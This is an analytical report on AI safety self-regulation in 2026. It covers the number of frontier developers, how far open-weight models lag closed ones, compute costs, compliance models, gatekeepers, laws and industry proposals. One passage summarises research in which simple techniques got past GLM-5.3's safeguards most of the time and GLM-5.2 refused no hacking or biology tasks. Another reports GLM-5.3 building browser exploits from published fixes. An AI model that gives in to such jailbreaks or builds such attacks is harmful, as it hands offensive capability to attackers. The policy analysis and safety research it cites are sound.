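By recent measures, far fewer developers are at the frontier. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the top scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and their best models were within three points of each other (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025 and described a far more crowded market for open-weight models.

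Training compute is a poor guide to which developers are capable. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below the European threshold. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150 but took an estimated 11 times as much compute to train. The list of twelve developers omits both Moonshot and DeepSeek, although anyone can download their models.

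### How far open-weight models trail

For misuse, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may matter more than either count, because a single open-weight release gives a capability to everyone who can run the model. Researchers estimate the lag by finding when a closed model first matched today's best open one, but they use different tests and different criteria for a match.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a composite of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a publicly available closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

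Epoch AI averaged open models' lag behind closed ones over the first five months of 2026, treating an open model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on a specialised cybersecurity index, though some of those scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK government's AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests, including simulated attacks on computer networks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

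| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 if the open model must score higher) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

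The lower figures probably understate the lag, because open-weight developers may tune their models to public tests. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The cybersecurity lag seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for models released during most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly from an average of three months in earlier years.

### Cheaper models, concentrated chips

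In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model, so the fall mainly increases the number of people who can afford to use one. The number of developers depends more on the cost of training.

A rough calculation suggests that 10²⁵ operations is no longer a high barrier. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that, 3,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost about $14 million. The full cost, which includes staff, data and failed experiments, is higher, but many companies and all rich governments could afford it.

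The world has computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit) used about 6 million of these at the end of 2025, according to central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Other developers therefore have plenty of chips with which to reach a fixed level. Catching the leaders is much harder because they keep expanding, as OpenAI did when its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

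The chips are also concentrated in one country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap limits how many Chinese developers can attempt the largest training runs, but it hardly affects how many can reach 10²⁵ operations, since a tenth of 20 million chips is more than 600 times what such a run needs. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models despite the gap.

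### Applying the limit on the number of firms

In the shared safety reputation model, a standard lasts only while there are at most δB/c developers, where δ is their patience, B is the industry's gain from the standard, and c is each developer's cost of complying. This assumes that developers are the same size, that the cost of complying is fixed, and that the standard ends when somebody discovers a breach.

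Nobody has measured B or c for frontier AI, so the formula can't give a maximum number of developers, but it can give the benefit a standard would need to bring for a given number of developers to comply with it. The table uses 5 developers for the frontier, 12 for Epoch AI's list, and 40 as a plausible figure for 2028. It assumes a δ of 0.9 for patient developers and 0.5 for impatient ones.

| Assumptions | 5 developers | 12 developers | 40 developers |
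|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, every breach discovered | 5.6c | 13.3c | 44.4c |
| Patient, a quarter discovered each period | 7.2c | 17.3c | 57.8c |
| Impatient, every breach discovered | 10c | 24c | 80c |
| Impatient, a quarter discovered each period | 25c | 60c | 200c |

If the benefit is 12.5 times one developer's cost, as in the earlier illustration, five developers can keep the standard in three of the four cases, and twelve can't in any of them. If the benefit is 60 times the cost, twelve can in all four cases and forty can in two. So there is no empirical basis for claiming that self-regulation fails at a particular number of AI developers.

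The comparison between columns is more reliable, because forty developers need eight times the benefit that five do regardless of how patient they are or how often breaches are discovered. It still assumes that the benefit stays the same as the number of developers grows and that compliance is mostly a fixed cost. The second assumption fits testing a model better than monitoring its users.

Developers also differ greatly in size, and a few large companies could keep to a standard while dozens of small ones ignored it. This works only if the public and governments don't blame the large companies for what the small ones do. After a catastrophe, they might well blame the whole industry, as they blamed the chemical industry after Bhopal.

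### Applying the chance that everyone complies

For a weakest-link risk, every developer that can reach the dangerous level has to comply. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Chance that each complies | 5 developers | 12 developers | 40 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 13% |
| 80% | 33% | 7% | 0.01% |

By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had published the safety policies they promised. If each developer had the same 10-in-16 chance of applying adequate safeguards, a group of only five would all do so about 10 per cent of the time. But publishing a policy is different from applying safeguards, and the companies at the frontier have done better than the rest.

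Developers don't really decide independently. If political pressure swings as it did in the earlier example, and each developer has an average 95 per cent chance of complying, all forty would comply 35 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they decided independently. A large group is still less likely than a small one to comply in full, but the difference is smaller.

In cybersecurity, at least one developer has already failed to comply. Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories, released GLM-5.3 in 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other tests of Zhipu's models had similar results. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially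 dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. At the level of hacking ability these models have reached, the chance that every developer complies is therefore zero, and adding careful developers can't raise it.

### How long can leading developers delay wide access?

Suppose only the leading developers put safeguards on a dangerous capability. If they have it privately for h months before release, and an open-weight model without effective safeguards matches it L months after release, they keep it from the general public for h + L months. With L between 3 and 10 months and h perhaps a month or two, the total is roughly 4 to 12 months.

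Holding a model back for longer doesn't necessarily lengthen this delay. If open-weight developers progress independently, they reach the same level on the same date regardless, so each extra month of h shortens L by a month. But some may train their models on the outputs of released closed models (distillation). If they depend on distillation, a later release delays them too.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and offered it only to selected defenders. In June Uren (2026) argued that open-weight models had already made the debate over such restrictions moot. That seems premature, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released that month, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In Fasano and colleagues' view, GLM-5.3 had abilities similar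 to Mythos Preview's by September, though it scored lower on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index (160 against 165). The restriction therefore gave defenders a lead of about five months, or slightly more if GLM has to equal Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox's published fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users.

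A few months may be enough time to fix a browser but not to prepare defences against biological weapons. The new US policy on DNA screening, for example, takes full effect eleven months after its publication. If open-weight models trailed the leading developers by about five months, and one of them could help novices make a pathogen, the leaders' safeguards would stop being effective before that policy took full effect.

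### Chip makers and cloud companies

A gatekeeper could extend the delay or make the number of developers matter less. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. These suppliers could refuse to train or run a model that lacks safeguards, much as browser makers refuse certificates from issuers that break the rules.

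Cloud companies have weaker reasons to turn away a developer than browser makers have to reject a bad certificate. Rejecting the certificate protects the browser maker's own users, whereas turning away a developer loses the cloud company a large customer and mostly protects people who don't use its services. Some cloud companies also compete with their customers. Google develops its own models, and SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. If a cloud company refused to supply a competitor, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was acting for safety or trying to cripple a rival.

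Some of the technology for such control already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of AI models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Open-weight models are another gap because people can run them outside the major cloud services.

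Cloud companies may not keep their influence over the largest open-weight models for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, control over cloud services could extend a delay of three to seven months to nearly a year, but hardly longer. Even that assumes small cloud companies also check their customers.

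Chip makers are fewer and act earlier in the process, which makes them stronger gatekeepers for the largest training runs. Export controls already use this position, although they are law rather than self-regulation. But a chip maker loses most of its influence once it sells a chip, unless the chip can be controlled remotely. It also has little control over a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which needs fewer than one in 6,000 of the world's chips.

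### Buyers and insurers

In v. Engelhardt and Maurer's examples, large buyers made suppliers follow stricter standards. A bank or government department could require an AI developer to apply its safeguards to every customer. This should work best on companies that sell access to closed models and need big contracts. A developer that gives its weights away can reach millions of users without signing any contract. Buyers also care most about failures that hurt them, such as leaked data, and may care little whether the model helps a stranger build a weapon.

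Insurers could charge careless developers more, as the nuclear operators' insurer does. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to price because there are no past losses to learn from. A developer with few assets also may not bother to insure against damages it could never pay.

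### What the new laws cover

Most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these requirements, and developers that sign it agree to outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

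California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, both require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but leave outside evaluation optional. Their main duties apply only to developers with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue of at least $500 million.

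Legal penalties can make compliance worthwhile regardless of how many competitors a developer has. If a regulator discovers a breach with probability q and imposes a fine F, a developer that cares only about money complies when the expected fine, qF, is at least the compliance cost, c. If compliance costs $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the fine has to be at least $40 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which by itself would not deter such a developer from a single breach. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, which is $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the cost of breaking either law.

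The laws are weaker against the developers that contribute most to weakest-link risk. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu in late 2025 and early 2026 were below 10²⁵ operations, so none would have triggered even the European presumption. The EU's AI Office can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers, but legislators removed the provision. A fixed compute threshold also misses abilities that developers add after training. Ansari notes that a model may need only a hundredth of the training compute to reach a given capability if it computes more while answering.

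### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

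A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could use up between about two-thirds and nearly all of the leaders' advantage if the best open-weight model is 93 days behind and its developer doesn't wait. This is an upper bound, because work that doesn't rely on the new model could continue, and leading companies have unreleased models not counted in Raschka's figure. Still, this suggests that the wait would have to apply to followers too, or be short enough for the leaders to stay ahead.

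OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

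Only the few companies near the limit would have to agree at first. But if they stopped there, open-weight developers could reach the limit within months and would have to agree too. Raising the limit steadily could keep the number of necessary signatories small, but it would let the most capable models become more powerful. A limit that stayed fixed for years would eventually need a law or gatekeepers to enforce it on everyone else.

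### Do such rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but half from one that earns $20 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it hurts the small one. Fewer developers would also mean less choice for customers and more power for the remaining companies.

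Supporters of SB 53 and RAISE can reply that the laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, so the burden falls on incumbents. This reply is convincing for duties like publishing a framework, but less so for a power to block training, which officials could use against a promising challenger.

The exemption also reduces safety, since a small developer can release a dangerous model. Governments could reduce the conflict by basing duties on what a model can do instead of on its developer's revenue, and by making compliance cheaper for small companies. They could offer free testing, for instance, much as free screening software has lowered the cost of checking DNA orders. But subsidies can't prevent people from removing the safeguards on a model that anyone may download and alter, so a rule strict enough to prevent the most dangerous releases would still restrict some small developers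 more than they would like.
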